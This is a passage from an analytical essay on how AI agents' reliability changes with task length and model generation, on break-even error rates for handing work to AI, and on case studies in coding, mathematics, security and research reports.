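Ord's model is too optimistic about short tasks. It predicts that the 50% horizon should be about three times the 80% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues measured ratios of four to six, and the ratios for the 2026 models range from four to ten. When METR (2026) checked its modelling choices, it found that the 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, which would bring the ratios closer to Ord's prediction but still leave them above it.

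Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, for how the risk of failure changes as a task goes on. The risk is constant when k is 1, as in Ord's model, and falls when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the result in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew his assumption that the risk is constant.

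A falling risk sounds like good news, but for a given 50% horizon it puts more of the failures into short tasks. These are the horizons that the three curves give for a model that completes half of all 10-hour tasks:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 9 minutes |
| METR's curve, β = 0.8 | 1.8 hours | 38 minutes | 2 minutes |
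| Weibull curve, k = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes | 31 seconds |

The curves that fit better roughly agree at 80% reliability but diverge above it. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted seven models better and METR's curve the other seven, so there is little basis for choosing between them. Ord now calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would spoil the result.

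Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30. If a half-hour job is cut into small pieces, AI might therefore be no more reliable on each piece than on the whole job, although all three curves are based on the assumption that it would be. The steep fall in success as tasks get longer may also be specific to METR's tasks, since MIT researchers found only a slow fall across a wider range of work.

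### Repairs, clustered failures and retries

Errors compound much less when an agent catches and fixes its own mistakes. Suppose it still gets 1% of steps wrong but corrects nine in ten of those errors. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an uncorrected error, and the agent completes the 100-step episode 90% of the time instead of 37%.

Kwa and colleagues saw agents getting better at recovering from mistakes. They read the records of 31 failed attempts by a GPT-4 model from 2023 and 32 by OpenAI's later o1. GPT-4 got stuck repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, and o1 in only two. But o1 gave up too early in 16, twice as many as GPT-4, so recovery was still far from reliable. People may recover better. In the same tests, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their risk of failure were constant over time, they would succeed on about 6% of 12-hour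 tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the falling risk that Hamilton found, even without repair. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on hard tasks and 100 hours on easy ones, with equal numbers of each and constant risk within each task. Its average success rate drops from 75% to 62% between one-hour and two-hour tasks, but only from 47% to 44% between 10-hour and 20-hour tasks. The risk seems to fall because the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks by then. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) has since proved that curves like METR's cannot rule it out. When β is below 1, as it is for all the 2026 models in the table, the same curve is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises during a task.

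If the risk of failure is constant within each task, requiring a model to succeed at the same task four times out of four should make its 50% horizon four times shorter. Zhao cites measurements of METR's data in which it became only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter. In 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, every run had the same result, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Failures are therefore even more concentrated in certain tasks than a constant risk would suggest. Zhao's tests don't support a risk that falls during a task, and for five leading models in METR's original data they count against it. A risk that rises during a task could explain this, but so could a poor match between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI.

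METR's results for GPT-5 show failures clustering in certain tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Its average error rate of about 50% would rule out handing off nearly any task, but some of these tasks may already be safe to hand off. A firm that does the same kinds of task every week could, with enough checks, identify those and leave the others to people.

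Clustering also limits how much retries help. If a reliable test can pick out a good result, an agent with an independent 50% chance per attempt will produce one within four attempts 94% of the time. But if the agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, never succeeds on another third and has an independent 50% chance per attempt on the rest, one attempt still succeeds half the time overall, while four attempts raise the rate only to 65%, and more attempts can't raise it above 67%.

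Testing partway through a task saves a lot of work. An agent whose steps are each 99% reliable needs an average of 273 steps to complete the 100-step episode if it tests only at the end and starts again after each failure. If it tests after every ten steps and repeats only the failed block, it needs an average of 111. Programmers can often write such tests with little effort, which makes long software tasks easier to hand off than one would expect from their step count.

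### From one task to a whole job

In a job, one person's mistake can also spoil other people's work. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this idea in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). Its name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Leaving out capital, the production function is:

output = B × n × q1 × q2 × … × qn

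Here n is the number of tasks, B is output per task when every task is done perfectly, and each q is the quality of one task, measured as the share of the product's value that remains after someone has done it. Ten tasks at a quality of 0.95 leave 60% of the value. Kremer used the function to explain why highly skilled people tend to work together, and why small differences in skill can accompany large differences in pay.

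The function also makes the loss from an AI error, L in the break-even formula, depend on the quality of the rest of the job as well as on the task itself. Suppose a perfect episode is worth $2,000 and takes ten tasks, and AI does one of them at a quality of 0.90 where a person would have managed 0.99. If people do the other nine at 0.99, the switch costs $164 in lost value. If they do them at 0.80, it costs only $24. If using AI saves $100 in wages, the first producer needs it to reach a quality of about 0.94 to break even, while the second needs only about 0.62. The best-run firms may therefore have the strictest thresholds.

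*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) describes an effect that works in the opposite direction. In its model, a worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among tasks, so handing one task to a machine leaves more time for the others. Suppose the worker spends two hours on each of five tasks and does each at a quality of 0.90, which keeps 59% of the episode's value. AI can do one of them at 0.85. If nothing else changed, the value kept would fall to 56%. But if the worker spends the two hours saved on the other four tasks and raises the quality of each to 0.93, the value kept rises to 64%. AI that is worse than a person at a task can therefore still improve the whole product, and a break-even rate for that task alone doesn't include this gain.

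Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together, even when the machines improve smoothly. Suppose automating one task gives the producer an extra half hour for each remaining task, which is too little to improve any of them, and the episode's value falls to 56%. Automating two tasks at the same quality frees four hours. If that is enough time to re-record weak passages and raise the quality of the other three tasks to 0.96, the episode keeps 64% of its value. Automating both tasks is then worthwhile, even though automating either one alone would look like a poor use of AI.

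Partial automation can also raise workers' incomes in this model, because better work on the automated tasks makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another in this way, indices of job "exposure" to AI, which add up risk task by task, overstate how many people will lose work.

This applies more to jobs whose tasks are closely linked. Multiplying the quality of each task together suits a software release, where one bad component can stop the whole product working. It suits a help desk much less, because a wrong answer to one customer doesn't spoil the answers to the rest. The gain from spare time also depends on the employer letting workers use it for the remaining tasks instead of cutting their hours.

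A firm whose tasks are closely linked could try AI on one task at a time, find no gain anywhere, and miss a profitable reorganisation that needs no new model. The missed gain is part of the backlog, even though every trial seemed to show that the AI wasn't good enough.

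## Whether reliability improves in jumps or gradually

On METR's tasks, AI nearly always succeeds when the work is short and usually fails when it is very long. If other work follows the same pattern, each better model will bring error rates on another group of tasks below their break-even levels, and the people who do those tasks will see AI go from useless to dependable within a year or two. If success on other work depends little on length, better models will instead become slightly more reliable on almost every task at once.

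### Thousands of job tasks, rated by workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) calls sudden progress of this kind a crashing wave and broad, gradual progress a rising tide. Their group, MIT FutureTech, tested which pattern fits AI progress on ordinary work. They started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation, and had GPT-4 pick out the tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of those tasks, each up to about 150 words long. Five models, drawn from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each example.

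The raters were Americans with at least six months' experience in the occupation, and they did not know that AI had written the answers. They scored each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see it. A score of 7 meant the manager could use the answer without edits, 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and 9 meant it was better. The results cover 6,648 tasks, 12,078 examples and 60,845 ratings. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 50% at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

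Mertens and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to AI success rates against the time a person would need for each task, as METR does. Success was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long, falling from 60% to 53%. When they fitted METR's original data the same way, the slope was four times as steep, which would lower success from 60% to 34%. In half of the 22 job families, task length made no statistically detectable difference to success.

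They tried to explain the gap. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed the slope of its curve. Errors in raters' estimates of task length would flatten the MIT curve, but the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference. The researchers think the kind of work matters more. METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems with a definite right result, while the MIT tasks are more open-ended. In their theory, the slope depends on how many steps in a long task rely on earlier steps being right.

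### How fast failures are falling

Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the leading models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from about 60% to just over 70%. The length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, but the failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. These rates differ so much because success falls by only about two percentage points when a task's length doubles, so a gain of two points is enough to double the length. Break-even calculations use the failure rate, so the slower figure is the relevant one.

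Getting from 30% failures to 1% takes about five halvings, or 11 to 14 years at that pace. This is somewhat too pessimistic, because Mertens and colleagues measured the halving time while failures were still common. On their fitted curve, the odds of success grow by about half each year, and the halving time shrinks towards 1.7 years as failures become rare. Starting from 30% in the third quarter of 2025, the curve gives these dates:

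| Failure rate | Years from 30% | Reached around |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (break-even for handing off podcast transcripts) | 3.3 | end of 2028 |
| 5% | 5.1 | late 2030 |
| 1% | 9.1 | 2034 |
| 0.16% (break-even for court transcripts) | 13.6 | 2039 |

The later dates come from extending a trend observed over little more than a year by a decade, and small differences in the shape of the curve matter most where failures are rare. Mertens and colleagues treat the trend continuing as the fast scenario, because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may both slow.

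Evidence from 2026, however, suggests that METR's doubling time has shortened by about 15%. If the failure rate on job tasks fell faster by the same proportion, going from 30% to 1% would take just under eight years.

One comparison suggests a larger change. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports on 507 business tasks in which agents have to change records in simulated company software, with 20 runs of each task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 22% of the tasks in every run. GPT-6 Astra, released within about six months of it, passed 47%. The share of tasks failed at least once fell from 78% to 53%, a drop that would take 1.2 to 1.5 years at the MIT halving times. One pair of models on a different measure cannot establish a new trend, but the MIT pace is probably too slow for late 2026. Even at twice that pace, reducing the failure rate from 30% to 1% would take more than four years.

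### What the raters could not see

The 70% success rate does not apply to all work. GPT-4 first filtered out more than a third of O*NET's tasks, mostly physical ones, and many of the remaining tasks are only partly text-based. For example, a builder's written safety plan can count as a success even though no construction was done.

GPT-5 also discarded any examples that depended on outside files or information, so those that remained, like most tests, contained everything needed to answer them. GPT-6 Astra is a year newer than the latest models in the MIT data, but it succeeded in only 58% of single runs in the simulated company software.

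Another difficulty is that answers were limited to 700 words, although the raters said half the tasks would take a person at least 2.75 hours. Mertens and colleagues point out that 84% of answers were under 600 words, so the limit rarely mattered. But the examples may still be smaller than the jobs they represent. If GPT-5 compressed a week's work into a 150-word scenario, the models faced an easier problem than the worker does, and the curve would look flatter than it should.

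The raters judged whether a manager would accept the answer, and managers accept some wrong ones. A false figure in a well-written report could earn a 7 and cause trouble months later. The true failure rate may therefore be higher than 30%, and the errors that nobody notices are the ones that cause larger losses in the break-even formula. Raters can also reject good work. Each example had about one rater, so the data can't show how often two would have agreed. If raters rejected 5% of faultless answers, the measured failure rate could never fall below 5%, however good the models became.

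### Two meanings of "70% reliable"

A rise in average success from 60% to 70% could mean that every task became somewhat more likely to succeed. It could also mean that a tenth of the tasks went from always failing to always succeeding and the rest did not change. The MIT ratings fit either explanation. Their flat curve is good evidence against tasks of similar length all becoming feasible at once, but AI could still improve suddenly on each task.

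The difference matters a great deal for hand-off. Suppose two models tidy 100 podcast transcripts a month, and both get 70% right. The consistent model is always right on the same 70 and always wrong on the other 30. The inconsistent model has a 70% chance of getting each one right. As before, a transcript costs $20 to tidy by hand and $1 with the AI, a check costs $8, and an uncaught error costs $100.

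Handing off a transcript to the inconsistent model costs an average of $31, which is more than doing it by hand. The producer does best by checking every transcript at $15 each, which saves $500 a month. With the consistent model, a producer who knows which 70 transcripts are safe can hand those off and have a person do the rest, which saves $1,330 a month. If the producer can't tell which are safe, they have to check them all and save only $500, as with the inconsistent model.

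*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives a smaller example of the same contrast. Two models each attempt ten tasks four times, and each passes 24 of its 40 runs. The first solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four. The second solves nine tasks some of the time but none every time. The second looks more capable because it can solve more tasks, but it isn't reliable enough to be safely left with any of them.

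Where checking is almost free, the inconsistent model has the advantage, because retries can fix only its failures.

### The Princeton reliability study

Average accuracy can't distinguish these cases, so Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how engineers judge aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars. From this they drew four dimensions of reliability and twelve metrics:

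| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task match | Success or failure; types of action; order of actions; time and cost |
| Robustness | Whether performance survives a change in conditions | Tool failures; changed data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
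| Safety | How often and how badly the agent breaks rules | Share of tasks without violations; severity of violations |

Outcome consistency, which measures whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail, matters most for the two meanings. For each task it equals (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

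Calibration measures whether an agent that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a successful run had higher stated confidence than a failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score combines the two as 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome.

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that browses the web and works with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only the 26 of its 50 tasks with no known errors. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail a fifth of the time and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They report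 safety separately because a rare disaster could go unnoticed in an average.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents handled broken tools well but did worse when someone reworded the request. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of attempting a task. The newest models broke fewer rules, though incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Calibration also improved, but on GAIA discrimination (how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures) did not, and for some of the latest models it got worse.

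### How much weaker reliability really is

The scores for individual agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* suggest a more encouraging view of consistency and a less encouraging one of predictability. One agent had an accuracy of 79% and an outcome consistency of 0.87. If its chance of success had been 79% on every task, its consistency over five runs would have been only about 0.47. A score of 0.87 means that it had mixed results on 14% to 20% of tasks and was right all five times on 63% to 75%. Its failures were therefore mostly concentrated in particular tasks, as with the consistent model above.

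The agent was much worse at telling which tasks those were. Its Brier score, on a scale where higher is better, was 0.80, and reporting 79% confidence after every task would have scored 0.83. The most accurate agent in the table, at 80%, had a discrimination of 0.54, barely better than chance. Because the agent's confidence is a poor guide, firms that want to hand off the safe tasks will have to identify them from their own records.

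Reliability improved less than accuracy, but the size of the gap also depends partly on the scale used. From the least accurate agent to the most accurate, accuracy rises from 17% to 80%, while the reliability score rises only from 0.69 to 0.85. The gap is smaller when measured by how far each falls short of a perfect score, since errors fall by a factor of four and unreliability by a factor of two. Robustness, which makes up a third of the reliability score, also had little room to rise because it was between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent.

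In an early version of the study, an error in the formula for outcome consistency gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results. Scores ranged from 30% to 75% in that version and from 55% to 87% in the corrected table. Agents could also find GAIA's answers in a file they could access and on public websites, both of which the team has since blocked. After the team made these corrections and added four newer models, accuracy still rose faster than reliability, and on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor.

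In *New Paper*, a post on the study's early version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan name three ways they could be wrong. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective. Very high accuracy might make reliability irrelevant, although they think this would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for unsupervised high-stakes work. Reliability may also be improving fast, even if more slowly than accuracy, since a straight line through their results reaches perfect reliability in three years. They don't believe progress will follow that line, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. The MIT curve has nearly the same property, since each tenfold reduction in failures takes about 5.6 years once failures are rare.

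Reliability engineers have mostly accepted the Princeton dimensions and want to add to them. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) add recoverability and governability, and want developers to report how often a system succeeds on every one of several attempts. They also count it as a success when a system detects that it is stuck and passes the work to a person. The transcript costs support this, since an agent that hands back a transcript it can't do costs the producer $21, while one that delivers a bad transcript without warning costs $101.

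### Consistency in newer models

GPT-6 Astra looks much more like the consistent model than its predecessors did. It succeeded in 58% of single runs on the 507 business tasks. If it had a 58% chance on every task, it would have passed 20 times in a row on only about two tasks in 100,000. It actually did so on 47% of the tasks, which accounted for four-fifths of its successes. Claude Opus 5 was similar and never failed on 48% of the tasks.

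Other recent models are far less consistent. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the Chinese model Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but only 18% every time. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, found that many models' scores fell by a factor of two or three when they had to succeed in all three attempts instead of at least one. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs and 12 every time. Measured consistency can also change between sets of runs. Sonnet's results varied on 25% of the 87 tasks in one set, and on 46% of a 50-task subset in another set with the same settings.

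Even after 20 successes in a row on a task, we can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 14%, which is not low enough to hand off a podcast transcript.

Toloka, a company that sells training data and testing to AI developers, analysed more than 75,000 runs by 18 models on private business tasks (de la Gueronniere, 2026, *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*). The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 52% of the tasks five times out of five. New versions of models became reliable on 16% to 49% of the tasks that the old version had passed only some of the time, but on only 1% to 7% of those it had always failed. Each new version also lost reliability on 0.6% to 2% of all the tasks.

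A model may therefore go from never succeeding at a task to sometimes succeeding, and then to always succeeding. De la Gueronniere takes the low rate for consistent failures as a sign that they come from misunderstanding company policy, which more attempts cannot fix. The evidence for this is mixed. When a GPT or Claude model failed the same task more than once, it made an identical mistake about three-quarters of the time. But in the example given, GPT-5.5 had to classify a refund as full or partial and was right in three of five runs, so a majority vote would have worked.

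Better scaffolding can also help models consistently solve tasks that they previously solved only sometimes. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 17 engineering simulation tasks, first with a single answer and then with two kinds of agent software. Most of the gains came from tasks that the model could already solve in some runs. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an estimated 79% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

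### How sharp thresholds add up to smooth growth

Suppose a firm has five kinds of job, with 100 tasks of each kind a month. Every task costs $20 by hand and $1 by AI, people make no mistakes, and nobody checks the AI's work. The jobs differ only in the cost of an error, which ranges from $59 to $950, so their break-even error rates are 32%, 16%, 8%, 4% and 2%. The 2% rate matches a January note in which METR (2026) says that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating.

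The table shows what happens as the AI's error rate repeatedly halves. The last column shows what would happen if all five jobs had a break-even rate of 4%.

| AI error rate | Jobs handed off | Monthly saving | Monthly saving if every break-even rate were 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 16% | 1 | $950 | $0 |
| 8% | 2 | $2,375 | $0 |
| 4% | 3 | $4,038 | $0 |
| 2% | 4 | $5,819 | $4,750 |
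| 1% | 5 | $7,659 | $7,125 |

The people who did each job would experience a sudden change, but the firm's total saving grows without a jump, by between $950 and $1,840 with each halving. With thousands of kinds of job, growth in the number of tasks done by AI would look smooth too.

When all the thresholds are the same, the first three halvings of the error rate save nothing, and the fourth saves half of what a perfect AI could. Something like this could happen in a trade where a regulator or insurer sets one standard for everyone. It is less likely across an economy, because tasks differ in their error rates as well as their error costs, which further spreads out the points at which they switch to AI.

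The table in this example probably overstates the value of the last few halvings of the error rate. METR warns that an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take more human work to fix.

If training stopped when the error rate was 4%, the firm would save only $4,038 a month, out of the $9,500 that a perfect AI would save.

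## Uses that opened with reasoning models and coding agents

Between late 2024 and 2026, people began giving AI whole software jobs, research mathematics and security work. These are the best candidates for uses that opened because a new model's error rate fell below break-even. But a burst of use after a release doesn't prove that the new model caused it, because people might have got the same results from an older model if they had tried.

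Three details help to separate the explanations. If earlier models failed at the job with similar tools, the use was not part of the backlog before. If use rose soon after the release, slow adoption was not the main obstacle. If checking took little effort, we may learn little from the case about work where checking takes a lot.

### How the two technologies work

Early chat models started answering straight away. A reasoning model first writes out its working, sometimes many pages, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Developers train it by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, such as equations or coding exercises, and the training strengthens the kinds of working that led to correct answers. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024.

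A coding agent runs a model in a loop. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes the simplest version, ReAct, in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Suppose a podcast's website lists episodes in the wrong order. The agent searches for the code that sorts them, runs it to reproduce the fault, changes a line and runs the site's tests. If a test fails, the error message goes back to the model, which tries something else. OpenAI's Codex uses the same kind of loop with better file-editing tools. Anthropic's Claude Code can also start extra agents to search the code or plan.

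The software developer Willison (2026) points out in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast* that people used to run and test ChatGPT's code themselves, and that agents now do this for them. This lowers both the error rate and the cost of checking. Suppose a small fix costs $100 by hand. A chat model's version costs $1, takes $40 of a programmer's time to test and is wrong half the time. If failed fixes are redone by hand, the average cost is $91. An agent's version costs $5, needs only $10 of checking and is wrong a fifth of the time, so the average falls to $35.

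Automatic tests therefore help during training and while the agent works, and they also save people time on checking. Work without such tests gets none of these benefits.

### Software

For years the main AI coding tool was autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. Agents that edit files and run commands became ordinary products in 2025.

Earlier models did much worse in similar loops. In its report of a METR talk, the conference series AI Engineer gives 50% time horizons of about 4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus and about 15 minutes for o1-preview, both from 2024. METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025. On METR's curve, with a β of 0.8, the three models would succeed on about 10%, 25% and 69% of one-hour tasks. If assistance broke even at a 55% error rate, as it did for the podcast transcripts, only GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would be worth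 using.

The early history of Claude Code fits this pattern. When Anthropic first released it in February 2025, it wrote perhaps 10% of the code of its creator, Boris Cherny. He recalls in *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny* that it "wasn't very good at it". His team was designing for the model it expected six months later. According to *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, the product suited its market poorly until Claude Opus 4 arrived. By December 2025, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had written every line of Cherny's last 259 code changes, according to a post of his quoted by Willison (2025). Cherny has an interest in promoting Claude Code, but that gives him no reason to invent its early weakness.

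Other developers describe a sudden change at the end of 2025. Willison dates it to November, when GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out. He says both were only incrementally better than their predecessors, but the code went from mostly working and needing very close attention to doing what he asked almost all of the time. In October, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had called the excitement about coding agents exaggerated. He went from writing 80% of his code by hand in November to having agents write 80% of it in December, according to *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened*.

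These accounts are self-reports, but they fit the abrupt switch that the break-even formula predicts for one person doing one kind of work.

Use and revenue grew fast in the following months. The figures below combine company statements with press estimates. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's February announcement, and the later Claude Code figures come from DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026). The Codex figures come from Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026), Kahn's *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (2026), OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) and the DoNews article.

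| 2026 | Claude Code, annualised revenue | Codex, weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Start of year | about $1.2 billion at most | about 600,000 |
| February to early March | over $2.5 billion | 1.6 million |
| End of April | over $10 billion | no figure |
| June | over $14 billion | over 5 million |
| August | about $15 billion | 20 million, probably including ChatGPT Work |

Use often rose within weeks of a new model, but something else usually changed at the same time. Anthropic opened Claude Code to the general public in May 2025, the month it released Opus 4. Every notes that OpenAI released a Codex desktop app and a new model, GPT-5.3 Codex, within weeks of each other in early 2026 and advertised the app during the Super Bowl. The head of the app's development believes it would have failed if OpenAI had launched it in November instead of February, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *OpenAI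 Codex lead on the new shape of product work*. In July, Codex reached 8 million users within days of GPT-5.6's release, but Dong reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that OpenAI moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app on the day the model came out.

A better model does not always bring a surge in new users. Claude Code's growth slowed to about 5% over the four weeks to August 10, although Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 in June. DoNews suggests that most of the easily persuaded programmers had already joined. They had clear tasks, existing code and tests, so they could tell more easily than other office workers whether the AI had finished the job.

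Despite these complications, slow adoption explains little of the earlier low use among programmers. They adopted agents in large numbers within a year of the first good ones. In early 2026, METR (2026) put Claude Code's share of all code changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, at about 4%. By then, many developers no longer wanted to join paid trials that required them to work without AI.

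### Rebuilding old video games

Volunteer teams used to take years to recover the source code of a commercial video game from the finished program, but by October 2026 they were doing it with AI. That month the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work, 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026).

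A program can check the rebuilt game with almost no effort by comparing it with the original. *Decompilation on Steroids* (TechSpot, 2026) gives this as the reason the job suits AI agents. Volunteers already made such comparisons before they had AI, so the check was not what changed.

The volunteers were skilled programmers who were keen to finish and needed no company's permission to try a new tool, so poor management or a lack of interest cannot explain why this didn't happen earlier. However, nobody seems to have run older models on the same games in the same agent software, so how much of the change came from the models can only be inferred from the timing.

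### Mathematics

The clearest comparison between older and newer models is in mathematics. In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath problem set, and the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. People had already tried the older models on these problems, and the models had failed.

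AI has since solved problems that no human had solved. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). In November, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) that the disproof passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies every logical step of a proof.

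When checking a solution is free and reliable, a very high error rate is acceptable. If an attempt costs $1,000 and a solution is worth $1 million, trying is worthwhile as long as more than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, so the break-even error rate is 99.9%. Wider use of 2024 models would still not have produced these proofs, because those models' chance of success was so close to zero that retries could not make up for it.

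The mathematical results are therefore strong evidence that new models open new uses, but weaker evidence for reliability thresholds, because the older models lacked ability rather than reliability. They also add little to near-term economic value, because few people would pay much for a proof this year. OpenAI ran the models itself, so no one had to wait for the technology to spread.

### Finding flaws in software

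Security work includes two new uses, which are finding weaknesses in programs and exploiting them by turning them into working attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, citing a leap in both skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a clear leap only in exploitation.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Exploitation is easy to check, because an attack on a test system either works or fails.

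The evidence on finding flaws is much harder to interpret. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious recorded flaws was about 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But people were also searching much harder, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for its models. The security company AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Recognising a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one, but the result suggests earlier models could have found at least some of them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of free software that people had reportedly already checked with several AI scanners.

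Some of this use was therefore part of the backlog. Organisations could probably have found many flaws earlier by spending more on the models they already had.

The new model also reduced the work of checking reports. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms, partly because it could test whether a suspected weakness was real, and that it judged severity better. Suppose a maintainer spends $200 investigating each report. If one report in ten is real, each real flaw costs $2,000 to confirm, but if half are real, it costs $400. Willison describes the opposite situation, in which inexperienced people put little effort into sending open-source projects polished but unverified ChatGPT reports of flaws, and maintainers have to check them.

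### Research reports with sources

An AI research assistant searches the web for several minutes, reads dozens of pages and writes a report with links to its sources. OpenAI's Deep Research, released in February 2025, used a version of the company's o3 reasoning model. Google had released a tool of the same name two months earlier. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model, so older models could do some version of the job.

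It is difficult here to separate the model's effect from the tool's. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared models on GAIA, the test of web research and file handling, in a general-purpose agent and in one designed for research. Some models were cheaper and more accurate in the research agent, while others were less accurate, more expensive or both.

Checking a report takes longer than checking code. Suppose a report has 40 links and each takes five minutes to check. Checking them all takes 3 hours 20 minutes, or about 40% of the eight-hour day a person would need to write the report. This is the same proportion as for the podcast transcripts, so assistance could still save time. But checking links only finds false statements. To find an important source that the report missed, the checker has to repeat much of the search, which cancels the time saved.

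People find these tools useful anyway because, as Narayanan said, a report does no harm until someone acts on it. The tools are therefore better suited to background reading, where the reader can tolerate a missing source, than to decisions that depend on a complete report.

### Separating the model from the tool

New scaffolding, also called a harness, arrived with almost every new model. If the scaffolding produced the gains, people could have gotten them from older models, and a halt on new models that still allowed better scaffolding would give up much less. The best way to find out is to change either the model or the scaffolding while keeping the other fixed.

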